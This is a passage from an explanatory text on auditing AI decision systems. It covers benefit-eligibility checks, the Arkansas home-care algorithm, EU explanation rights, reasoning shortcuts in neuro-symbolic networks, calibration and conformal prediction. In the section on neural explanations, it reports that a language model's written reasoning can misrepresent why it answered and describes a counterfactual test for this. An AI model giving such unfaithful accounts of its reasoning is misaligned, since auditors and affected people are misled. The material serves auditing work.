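The man accepted these amounts but testified that someone had told him the unemployment benefit would not count. Without it, his income would be $728.11, well below both limits, so the case depends on whether the benefit counts. But he disputed the rule rather than a fact, and the state's regulations expressly list unemployment compensation as income. The hearing decision upheld the county.

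A program could also have shown him how far he was from the limit. With the same wages, he would have met the higher limit if his unemployment benefit had been at most $624.77 every two weeks instead of $900. He testified that the benefit might soon end, which could not change the decision under review but could matter if he applied again.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a system to check whether the reasons an agency gives can justify its decision. OpenAI's o1 language model translates the regulations and the agency's explanation into formulas, and links each regulatory formula to its source. A program extracts the facts from the hearing record. A solver then tests whether the rules, facts, explanation and outcome can all be true together. If they cannot, it returns a set of them that conflict and names the provisions involved. A conflict means the stated reasons don't support the outcome,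 though the outcome might still be right for another reason.

The system was tested on 50 hearing cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case was run once with the real outcome and once with the outcome reversed, so that, for example, an explanation citing excess income was paired with an approval. The solver gave the expected answer 97.7% of the time, and its only errors were in the student cases.

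It was less precise about which provision the decision had broken. Its F1 scores, where 1 means it named exactly the right provisions, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the expected provision was consistently among those named. If so, a score of 0.51 means only about a third of the provisions named in income cases were the expected ones.

The reversed outcomes are obvious contradictions, and real mistakes are usually subtler. The formulas printed for the San Diego case would also miss an important kind of error. The rule has this form:

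income > limit ⇒ not eligible

Suppose the county ended the benefits of someone with an income of $1,000 and blamed excess income. The condition is false, so the rule allows either outcome and the solver finds no contradiction. To catch a wrongful denial, the encoding also needs a rule in the other direction, which allows a denial only on a recognised ground:

not eligible ⇒ income > limit, or lives in another county, or …

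An auditor of a benefits system should test for this, because wrongful denials are the errors that applicants are most likely to challenge.

### When the explanation reaches a neural network

In the drug-factory case, the auditor can use the process model and the checking layer's log to see what the program computed. But for the reasons behind a severity rating, the auditor has only the language model's own explanation, which is also generated text. Rombach and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent why it gave an answer.

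An auditor can still test a stated reason by changing the input. Suppose the model classifies a contamination as "minor" and its stated reason is that the contamination stayed in one container. The auditor deletes the sentence about the container from the report and runs the model ten times. If it returns "minor" every time, the classification did not depend on that sentence. If it returns "major" nine times, the sentence influences the classification, but this does not show that the stated reason describes how the model reached it. The test also requires access to the same version of the model.

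Some systems use a neural network only to put a formal result into words. In this case a stricter test is possible, because the original is available for comparison. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, train one network to explain a certificate and a second to rebuild the certificate from the explanation alone. A program then compares the two certificates:

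soundness = shared facts / facts in the rebuilt certificate

completeness = shared facts / facts in the original certificate

If the original has five facts and the rebuilt version has four, three of them correct, then soundness is 3/4 and completeness is 3/5. Low soundness suggests that the explanation contains something invented, and low completeness suggests that it omits something.

On 420 certificates about financial compliance, the trained networks scored 90.0% for soundness, while the best of 16 pairings of general language models scored 76.1%. However, the system reached 90.0% by using the same comparison program to help it choose among several ways of generating the text. Its best single setting scored only 61.7%. A perfectly sound explanation can still omit a fact that a challenger needs, so an auditor should ask for scores on both soundness and completeness.

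A reader may miss a mistake even when the explanation is faithful. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that their system reveals violations in explanations that seem reasonable to human readers, but they did not test any readers. In an experiment by Vatsa and colleagues, reviewers did much better once a program had worked out what a policy allowed, which indirectly supports the use of contrastive and counterfactual answers. But the experiment tested people on general rules, and someone challenging a decision about their own life may read more carefully or know less about the system.

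### How disclosure exposed errors in Arkansas

In January 2016, Arkansas began using a computerised method to decide how many hours of home care to give people with disabilities and frail older people, according to *Court Ordered Information*, a page by the state's human services department. A nurse asked a long list of questions, and the program used the answers to about 60 of them to sort people into categories, each with a number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours a week. After the change, she was due to receive 32, although her condition had not improved, and neither she nor the nurse could tell why.

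The method consisted of explicit rules, which fill about 20 printed pages, but the people affected had not seen them. The rules became public only after Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people on low incomes, sued the state. In court, its lawyer Kevin De Liban asked Brant Fries, who had helped design the method, to work out one client's category from her assessment. Fries began the calculation, and after a break the state admitted that its program had put her in the wrong category and agreed to restore her hours.

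The Markup (2020) reports that the software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The vendor admitted a coding error for cerebral palsy. For diabetes, it had installed a version of the method that left the condition out. Fries denied that this was an error, since New York used the same version, so part of the dispute was about which rule Arkansas should have had rather than whether the vendor had coded it correctly.

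Other complaints concerned the assessors' entries and the hours the state allotted. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated, which was literally true but misleading about the need for care. The state chose the number of hours for each category, and debugging could not show whether that number was generous enough.

Ordinary appeals had exposed almost none of this. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. A person who knows only the final number of hours cannot tell a coding error from a harsh policy. The state later gave people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. This is a simple contrastive explanation, which helps to show why they received fewer hours than the year before. But it would not reveal a coding error if the answers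 stayed the same and only the program changed.

In a separate case, a state court barred the method in May 2018 because the department had adopted the rule without giving proper notice of the change. A challenge can therefore succeed even when the facts and encoding are correct, if the rule itself lacks legal force. Three people who sued later over cuts to their care received $120,000 each in a $460,000 settlement, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

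### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

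The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

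The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A symbolic layer can check this directly by running the counterfactual test described above.

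The ruling also means that giving someone a long rule trace may not satisfy the law, even if every line is correct. The organisation should keep the full trace for an auditor or court and give the person a short account of the data it used, the rule that decided the case, and the change that would have reversed the result. The person has a separate right to see their own data and check it for mistakes.

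Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* requires the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a benefit decision that an official makes after reading a program's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that the GDPR's right takes precedence when both could apply.

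The GDPR's wording may still change. The European Commission proposed amendments to Article 22 in a package to simplify digital laws. The digital-rights group European Digital Rights (EDRi) reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop these amendments. The member states agreed their position in October 2026. Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

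These rights protect individuals affected by decisions, so a company that disputes a purchasing plan or a torque record usually has to rely on its contract. The contract should therefore specify who must disclose what in a dispute.

### Missing evidence and trade secrets

An organisation that must explain a decision may lack the information to do so. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes decisions produced by a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, often controlled by different organisations. A company often logs what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result. Under Article 86, for example, a bank must explain a decision even if only its supplier has these details.

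The Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the court noted that a lender would probably not know how the agency had calculated a score and so could not explain it. The court treated the scoring itself as an automated decision, which made the agency responsible for explaining it. Bird & Bird objects that the ruling is hard to apply when a score is only one of several factors. Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty with contracts that require suppliers to store the evidence and provide it on request. They should test this with a real decision before a dispute begins. Arkansas, for example, did not know that its vendor had installed the wrong calculation.

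A supplier may have the evidence but refuse to disclose it, claiming it is a trade secret. This objection has some merit because rules can be costly to develop, and a competitor could reconstruct some of them from counterfactual answers. For example, if an approval depends on one income threshold between $0 and $1,024, ten well-chosen yes-or-no queries can locate it to within a dollar.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot withhold information from a person just by declaring its method secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law also cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

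Explicit rules make a compromise easier because the company can give the person the facts and rules that determined their result without revealing the rest of the rulebook. A court-appointed expert can rerun the full system in confidence to check that this explanation is accurate and to look for errors affecting other people, which the explanation would not reveal. The objection to disclosure is weakest for encoded statutes, because the law is already public and the company's version is supposed to match it.

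## Testing whether the system's symbols mean what they say

Rerunning a decision on its recorded facts cannot show whether the symbol "red light" in the record stands for red lights. A network can attach a symbol to the wrong thing while the system still chooses the right action every time.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a self-driving car to illustrate the problem. A network identifies two facts from each camera image, whether there is a pedestrian and whether there is a red light. The car stops if either is true and otherwise goes. Developers often train such networks only on the correct actions, because labelling the facts in every image is expensive. Training then rewards any facts that lead to the right action.

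Suppose the network learns a "red light" symbol that fires for both red lights and pedestrians, and a "pedestrian" symbol that never fires. The car stops for every pedestrian and never breaks its rule. But when it stops for a pedestrian at a green light, the audit trail wrongly records a red light as the reason.

A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when the system gives correct, rule-abiding answers while its symbols stand for the wrong things. Unlike an ordinary recognition error, such as missing a pedestrian in fog, it does not make the system's actions less accurate.

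### A new rule makes the error dangerous

Suppose a manufacturer reuses the network in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light if there is no pedestrian on the road:

| Scene | Network reports | Car, ordinary rule | Ambulance, emergency rule | Correct action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | red light | stop | go | go |
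| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | **go** | stop |
| Pedestrian and red light | red light | stop | **go** | stop |

The ambulance drives on in both scenes with a pedestrian, although the emergency rule is correct and nobody has changed the network.

Formal verification would not catch this. An engineer could prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true, and the proof would be valid because the symbol is never true. Further training can also spread the error. If a developer adds a rule about stop signs, the network may learn to treat the signs as red lights too.

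### Counting the shortcuts

The car can face four situations: neither a pedestrian nor a red light, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. A *mapping* lists what the network reports in each one. The car may go only in the first situation, so the network must report that one correctly. In each of the other three, the car must stop, and any of three reports will make it do so. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that always lead to the right action. One is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts. With 15 of them, the ambulance would drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian.

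In general, if M combinations of facts lead to the same action, they multiply the number of mappings by M^M. Suppose the network also reports green lights, and the car may go only if the light is green. Then one of the eight combinations allows the car to go and the other seven make it stop, which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings. The count assumes that the network can learn any mapping, so it measures how many mappings the rule allows, not how likely a shortcut is.

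No number of extra images labelled "stop" or "go" would help the system learn the correct mapping, because all 27 mappings give the right action for every image.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues confirmed this in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), using the task of deciding whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. The training data covered every combination, and the networks even received the true bits as input. For each of three training methods, the researchers collected 30 models with nearly perfect answers, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, again with every combination in the data, between 83% and 100% of the models learned a shortcut, depending on the method.

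New data can help if it contains new combinations that the rule distinguishes. Suppose a network learns digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the meaning of 5, and therefore of 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes 3 and 2. New combinations can't help with the car's rule, because the data already covers all four situations.

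### When correct answers are enough

The car's rule is symmetric because swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves it unchanged, so correct actions cannot show which symbol is which. Rules about time can be symmetric too. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before reaching a door. The agent can confuse the two symbols and still win every game. A rule that required the pickaxe first would expose the confusion.

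If only the intended mapping from images to symbols produces the correct answers, a network that fits the training answers perfectly must also have the right symbols. This theorem assumes that each image determines the facts, that the facts determine the answer, and that the reasoning method penalises a network for splitting probability between facts that lead to different answers. Real networks rarely fit their data perfectly, so an auditor still has to test the symbols.

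In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) count how many ways of assigning meanings to the network's outputs satisfy the rules. In their first example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to add up to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules. One is the intended assignment, and the other seven are shortcuts.

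A quick test for shortcuts is to swap two meanings in the intended assignment and see whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. But there can be shortcuts even when every such swap breaks the rules. Suppose the only rule about a traffic light is that its phases repeat in the order red, green, amber. Swapping any two names reverses the order and breaks the rule, but changing red to green, green to amber and amber to red preserves it.

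Takemura and colleagues therefore wrote a program that excludes the intended assignment and searches for any other that satisfies the rules. If it finds none, the rules determine the meanings; if it finds one, an engineer has a shortcut to investigate. No known method is fast for every set of rules, but the program took about half a second on its largest test cases, which had 21 outputs.

By default, the program considers only one-to-one assignments. An auditor should also run it without this restriction, because a network can merge two concepts into one symbol. In a task involving digits, the rules allowed one shortcut with the restriction and 35 without it.

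The program found at least 10,000 shortcuts for each of two driving tasks and stopped counting at that number. The researchers had represented these tasks with only a few made-up examples, so the full training data might allow fewer shortcuts. To remove the shortcuts from one task, the program had to fix the meanings of all 21 outputs individually. It failed to remove them all from the other task within 100 rounds.

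### How to test the symbols

An auditor can run such a search before anyone trains a network. *countrss*, a program in the benchmark suite rsbench, instead estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. Either result shows the auditor where to look, but the auditor can find out what the network has learned only by testing it after training.

For each concept, people should label a sample of the raw images without seeing the network's output, and the auditor should compare their labels with the facts the network reported. Overall accuracy can hide a shortcut when a concept is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 recorded scenes contain a pedestrian, ten of those also have a red light, and the network's only error is to report every pedestrian as a red light. Its "red light" symbol is wrong in only 20 scenes, so it is 98% accurate. Its "pedestrian" symbol is 97% accurate even though it misses the pedestrians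 in all 30 scenes. The auditor should therefore report misses and false alarms separately for each symbol.

The auditor should test the symbols on cases that separate easily confused concepts. Ordinary recordings may contain few pedestrians at green lights, so the auditor should collect or stage such scenes. A balanced set might have 50 scenes of each combination of red or green light, with or without a pedestrian. The faulty "red light" symbol would fire in 150 of these 200 scenes, including 50 without a red light, and "pedestrian" would fire in none of the 100 scenes that contain one. Pairs of images are especially informative. If the auditor photographs a junction at a green light with and without a pedestrian and the "red light" symbol changes, the symbol is responding to the pedestrian.

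*Concept collapse* measures how much the network merges distinct situations. It equals 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible combinations of facts and p is the number that the network ever outputs. The faulty network outputs two of four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A network that swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" would score 0, so this measure cannot replace the comparison with labels.

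If labels are unavailable, the auditor can apply a different rule to the same facts in simulation and check the actions. The emergency rule exposes 23 of the 26 shortcuts. The other three involve errors only about the traffic light, and only when a pedestrian is present, so the errors don't change the action under either rule. A third rule that depended on the light alone would expose them.

**Disagreement among several trained models.** The developer trains the same system several times from different random starting points. If the models produce the same actions but different facts, such as a pedestrian in one and a red light in another, the rules and data don't determine what the symbols mean. Matching facts are weaker evidence that the symbols are correct, because all of the models may have learned the same shortcut. An outside auditor usually needs the developer's help with this test,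 since it requires the training data.

### How far facts and answers diverge

The best evidence from real driving comes from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images. The system uses 21 yes-or-no facts, such as "road clear", to choose among moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, a method that applies the rules whenever it makes a prediction. They scored its predictions of both actions and facts by F1, which combines misses and false alarms, here on a scale from 0 to 100. When trained only on actions, the system scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for facts.

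Shortcuts explain only part of that gap. A network trained only on labelled facts scored 60.3 for the facts, so much of the remaining error probably comes from hard images and poor labels. The labels were especially poor for left turns, where many images were missing labels for facts that were present. The difference between 39.4 and about 60 is a better guide to how much training on actions alone lowered the score.

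The gap can be much larger on artificial tasks. In one test, networks learned to add handwritten digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, in which both digits were even or both were odd. A network could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every training sum right. One method scored 98.1 for the sums but 0.3 for the digits, so an auditor who checked only the sums would have missed the failure.

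These networks date from 2023. Newer ones recognise objects better, but that does not remove the ambiguity, which comes from the rules and the training data.

### Comparing the remedies

The figures below are F1 scores from Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments unless the table states otherwise:

| Remedy | Main cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Label the facts | People must annotate many images | Driving: facts rose from 39.4 to 60.5, actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2 |
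| Add a second task | A second set of correct answers | Digits: facts scored 0.0 with sums alone, 37.6 with products alone and 99.8 with both |
| Edit the rules | Expert time | Takemura and colleagues' program needed one or two added constraints for digit tasks and 21 for a driving task |
| Process each object separately | A reliable way to isolate objects | Affected models fell from 83–100% to 0% on two simple tasks with complete data |
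| Encourage the network to use all its symbols | Very little | Driving: facts rose from 39.4 to 48.1, actions from 71.4 to 72.1 |
| Signal ambiguity | Several networks, or one more complex network | Removes no shortcuts, but marks doubtful facts |

Labelling is the most direct remedy, and the developer can start with the concepts that matter most. In the pedestrian example, labelling only whether a pedestrian is present reduces the 27 possible mappings to four. Labelling the red light as well leaves only the correct one. But in the worst case, people must label every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no fact, reaching more than two million with 21 facts.

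A version that needs less labelling uses a few labelled examples of each concept as *prototypes*, and the network classifies new images by their similarity to these prototypes. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), this provably reduces shortcuts if the concepts are reasonably easy to separate, but engineers must design a new training objective for each task. The method has removed shortcuts on digits and simple shapes but not on BDD-OIA.

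Adding a second training task rules out shortcuts only if it distinguishes concepts that the first task does not. In the experiment, sums and products together determine the digits, but sums combined with the question "is the first digit larger?" can still leave a shortcut. For the car, training on the emergency rule as well as the ordinary one reduces the 27 mappings to four.

Editing the rules can take little work when they omit a true fact about the world. For example, a developer could add that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A "red light" symbol that activates for a pedestrian at a green light would then break this rule, provided the network recognises green lights correctly and the data include such scenes. Marconato and colleagues list no benchmark results for this approach. The approach is also limited, because adding a constraint to the rule for addition would change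 what addition means.

Processing objects separately would solve the pedestrian example. If one part of the network handles the traffic light alone and another handles the road alone, only the correct mapping satisfies the rule. But another program must first find the traffic light and the road in the image, and it can make mistakes. Separate processing is also not enough when important combinations are missing from the data. The network that scored 0.3 for its digits already processed each digit separately.

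If some shortcuts remain, the system can at least flag which facts are doubtful. A method called *bears* trains five to ten networks in a way that favors different mappings. When a pedestrian is at a green light, half the networks might detect a pedestrian and the other half a red light. All of them make the car stop, but the average confidence in each symbol is only 0.5. An auditor can see that the networks agree on the action but not on the reason for it, and can ask people to label those two concepts first.

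A single network that treats the two facts as independent cannot express this kind of doubt. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, it also gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, in which case the car could go. *NeSyDM*, a newer method, avoids this with one network that fills in the facts step by step, so that each can depend on the others.

Renaming the symbols after training works only in simple cases. A developer can swap the labels back if a network has consistently exchanged "pedestrian" and "red light", but renaming can't recover the difference if the network has merged the two.

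### Vision-language models

Many systems now get their facts from a general vision-language model that nobody trained through the rules, as in the screw-fastening example, so the model could not adapt its symbols to a rule like the car's stopping rule. It learned from huge numbers of captioned images, and Marconato and colleagues expect this training to work somewhat like concept labels and added tasks. But they also cite evidence that these models can fail to identify basic visual concepts, and that language models asked to invent both symbols and a program can get accurate results from poorly grounded symbols.

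Correct answers can still hide wrong facts, because many rules tolerate mistakes. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, used a vision-language model to read simple images and an exact logical program to apply the rules. They then trained the model on labelled facts from images with fewer objects and tested it again. The results are for the largest version of each task:

| Task | Facts correct, before | Answers correct, before | Facts correct, after | Answers correct, after |
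|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 52.1% | 52.1% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Is the number of ones odd? | 48.8% | 60.3% | 74.9% | 83.8% |
| Do all objects of the same shape have the same colour? | 62.4% | 92.2% | 85.8% | 97.4% |

In the last task, the model got at least one fact wrong in more than a third of the images, but fewer than 8% of its answers were wrong. So for nearly 30% of all images, it reached a right answer from wrong facts. In the addition task, a misread digit almost always changes the sum, so the answers are about as accurate as the facts. In the second task, two misread digits can cancel out. An auditor can treat correct answers as evidence of correct facts only to the extent that the rule would turn a wrong fact into a wrong answer.

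The model in the main tests had only seven billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter version recognised the objects much better. The images were also far simpler than images of a street or a factory. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model misreads a scene, but the effect of a tolerant rule does not depend on the model.

Further training can bring back the original problem. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on final answers to the colour question, without a separate rule program, it answered almost perfectly for images with three objects but scored only 57.8% with seven. Training on labelled facts and leaving the rules to the program gave 97.4%. An auditor should ask the supplier whether anyone adapted the model after its general training and, if so, whether they used labelled facts or only correct outcomes. If they used only outcomes, the auditor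 needs the full set of tests for shortcuts. Otherwise, the auditor still needs the labelled sample and the confusable cases. For the screw robot, that means showing the model M4 screws as well as M3 ones, because a model that called every small screw "M3" would pass any test that used only M3 screws.

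## Limiting the damage from wrong perceptions

Even a vision model whose "M3" symbol really stands for M3 threads will sometimes misread a screw. The screw robot's rules rely on five facts from its vision model: screw 12 is a screw (0.93), hole A is a threaded hole (0.88), tool 1 is a screwdriver (0.91), the screw has an M3 thread (0.70), and the tool is a Phillips driver (0.82). If each score is a true probability and the errors are independent, the chance that all five facts are right is

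0.93 × 0.88 × 0.91 × 0.70 × 0.82 ≈ 0.43.

The errors are probably not independent, because one patch of glare can spoil several readings at once. Without assuming independence, the chance that all five facts are correct is between 24% and 70%. It cannot exceed 70%, the score of the least certain fact. It is lowest if no two errors occur together, which gives 1 − (0.07 + 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.30 + 0.18) = 0.24.

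The rule checks show none of this, because they return "true" whatever the scores are. Wickramarachchi and colleagues keep the scores so that the planner can hold back doubtful facts, but they don't set a threshold.

Some mistakes do little harm, so the 43% is not the chance of a safe result. If the screw is really M4, it won't go properly into an M3 hole, and the limit on how steeply the torque may rise should stop the robot. An auditor should work out which wrong facts lead to damage and which lead only to a second attempt.

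### Are the scores true probabilities?

The calculation needs *calibrated confidence*, which means that about 90% of the facts scored 0.9 are true. To measure calibration, the auditor can reuse the labelled sample of ordinary images from the symbol tests, group the model's readings by score, and compare each group's average score with the share that was correct. Here is an invented result for 1,000 thread readings:

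| Score | Readings | Average score | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.62 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 90% | 0.06 |

The *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap weighted by the number of readings, is 0.084. This model is overconfident throughout. For example, readings scored around 0.96 should be wrong one time in 25 but are wrong one time in ten. An engineer can replace each score with the measured share of correct readings in its group, then check the new scores on fresh images.

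A calibrated model can still fail to tell thread sizes apart. If 70% of the factory's screws are M3, a model that labels every screw M3 with a score of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but never identifies an M4, so the auditor also needs the error counts for each thread size. Checking high scores also requires large samples. A model that errs 3% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of getting 100 readings in a row right, so a perfect record on 100 images doesn't show that a score of 0.99 is justified.

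Wickramarachchi and colleagues propose recalibrating the model using the results of the robot's work. This takes little effort, but the robot gets no results for the screws it rejected, so mistaken rejections would go unnoticed.

### Checking a plan against every likely value

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single reading with a set of values that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It works even if the model's own scores are badly calibrated, although the sets then tend to be larger. For screw threads, the procedure is:

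1. Collect N labelled images. For each, record an error score, here 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true thread.
2. Sort the error scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k.
3. For a new screw, keep every thread size whose error score would be no larger than that.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the standard formula for the position:

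k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean "round up", and α is the permitted error rate. With 199 calibration images and a target of 95%, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190. The new screw's error score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 200th among all the scores, so it is at least 95% likely to be no larger than the 190th smallest calibration score.

If this 190th score is 0.80, the set contains every thread size the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. Suppose the model gives screw 12 a probability of 0.70 for M3, 0.25 for M4 and 0.05 for M2.5. The set is then {M3, M4}, and the plan checker runs once for each member. The plan passes with M3 and fails with M4, so the robot needs a better measurement before it tightens anything. If the plan had passed with both, the doubt about the thread would not have mattered.

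The method also works for quantities. Suppose a car must keep a gap of 26.2 metres, its sensor reads 26.8, and the 190th smallest calibration error is 0.8 metres. The true gap could be anywhere from 26.0 to 27.6 metres, so the car cannot count the rule as met.

When a plan depends on several uncertain facts, the checker has to try every combination of their possible values. If there are five facts, and the set of values kept for each one includes the true value 95% of the time, all five sets are guaranteed to be right together only 75% of the time. To raise that guarantee to 95%, each set needs to be right 99% of the time, which takes at least 99 calibration images per fact.

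### What the 95% leaves out

The guarantee assumes that new cases are statistically similar enough to the calibration cases that the order of the cases carries no information. A new supplier's black-coated screws would violate this assumption, and the formula would not show it.

The 95% is also an average over all cases. If nine in ten screws are M3, a method that covers 99% of the M3 screws and only 59% of the M4 screws still reaches 95%. The thread rule is there to catch the M4 screws. An engineer can calibrate each thread size separately, but needs enough labelled examples of the rarer sizes.

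For a moving machine, the average hides bad places as well as bad cases. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes a way to cover every position. Engineers measure the error at sample positions and add a margin for those in between:

largest measured error + (L₁L₂ + 1)ε

Here ε is the greatest distance to a sampled position, L₁ limits how fast the sensor reading changes as the machine moves, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the reading. If L₁L₂ is 4 and ε is 0.1 metres, the margin is 0.5 metres. For a camera, L₁ can be very large, since a small sideways movement may bring a hidden pedestrian into view.

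Errors also accumulate over time. A car that needs 95% confidence over a drive of 50 readings can divide the permitted 5% error equally among the readings, which leaves 0.1% for each. This requires at least 999 calibration drives and produces error margins so wide that the planner may find no safe route.

Geng and colleagues narrowed the margins by setting a separate one for each region, because perception errors depend heavily on where the machine is. They simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car turning a corner in 50 steps, using 21 laser distance readings at each step. Its errors were largest near the corner. They used 1,000 drives to choose the regions, 1,000 to set the margins and 2,000 to test them. They then calculated every position the car could reach if its errors stayed within the margins.

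With a 95% target, the new margins, which varied with place, gave a calculated minimum distance of 21.1 cm between the car and the walls, compared with 20.0 cm for margins that varied with time. The new margins held in 97.4% of the test drives. Both calculations took about 200 hours, too long to repeat them on the road, and the extra centimetre is a small gain for the added complexity.

In the other test, a simulated car climbed a hill using deliberately blurred camera images. The network had trained on sharp images, but the margins still held in about 95% of runs because the calibration images were blurred too. An auditor should therefore compare operating conditions first with the calibration data and then with the training data.

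### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* specifies how wrong the perception module may be. For each true state x, it defines a set M(x) of permitted readings. To argue that the system is safe, engineers prove that the controller stays safe whichever reading in M(x) it receives, and they measure how often the module's readings fall within M(x). *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) sets out an early version of this approach.

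For the car, a contract might allow the reported gap to exceed the true gap by at most two metres. Then, if the controller always keeps the reported gap at least two metres above the required one, the true gap is long enough. This step of the proof doesn't require looking inside the network.

Measuring the rate of compliance takes more work. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applies contracts to camera-guided aircraft landing, uses Hoeffding's inequality to choose the number of samples. An engineer needs about 600 independent samples to be 95% sure that the true rate is at most five percentage points below the measured rate, and about 15,000 to narrow the gap to one point. As with conformal prediction, the samples must come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

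Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract while the car drives. The car doesn't know the true state x, so it cannot look up M(x). Instead, their system uses each reading to estimate the set of true states that could have produced that reading, picks the riskiest, and steers and brakes as if that state were real. If the road ahead could be clear for anything from 15 to 22 metres, the car acts as if only 15 metres were clear.

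They tested this on simulated cars that had to stay in lane behind another vehicle. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, three controllers, and six kinds of weather from clear skies to heavy fog and rain:

| Source of the car's information | Safe scenarios |
|---|---|
| Perfect information from the simulator | 54 of 54 |
| Neural networks alone | 9 of 54 |
| Neural networks with the correction | 42 of 54 |

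The controllers were sound, so perception caused all 45 failures, which all happened in fog or rain. The correction prevented 33 of them. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the estimated set at some point, so the proof no longer applied. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The corrected cars took only 2.8% longer on average than cars with perfect information.

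The correction has two weak points. Its estimate of the possible states comes from another neural network, which learned from three hours of simulated driving. The proof also assumes that an action safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the others. This is reasonable for braking behind a car but doubtful for steering, because when a car could be near either edge of its lane, no single steering adjustment suits both cases.

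### Proofs about the network itself

Ideally, an engineer would prove that the perception network is right for every possible input. Verification tools can already prove some things about networks by replacing each input with a range and calculating the range of every later value. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges widen quickly because the simplest version of the method doesn't track how values are related. For example, it calculates that a − a lies between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Better methods track more relationships but take longer.

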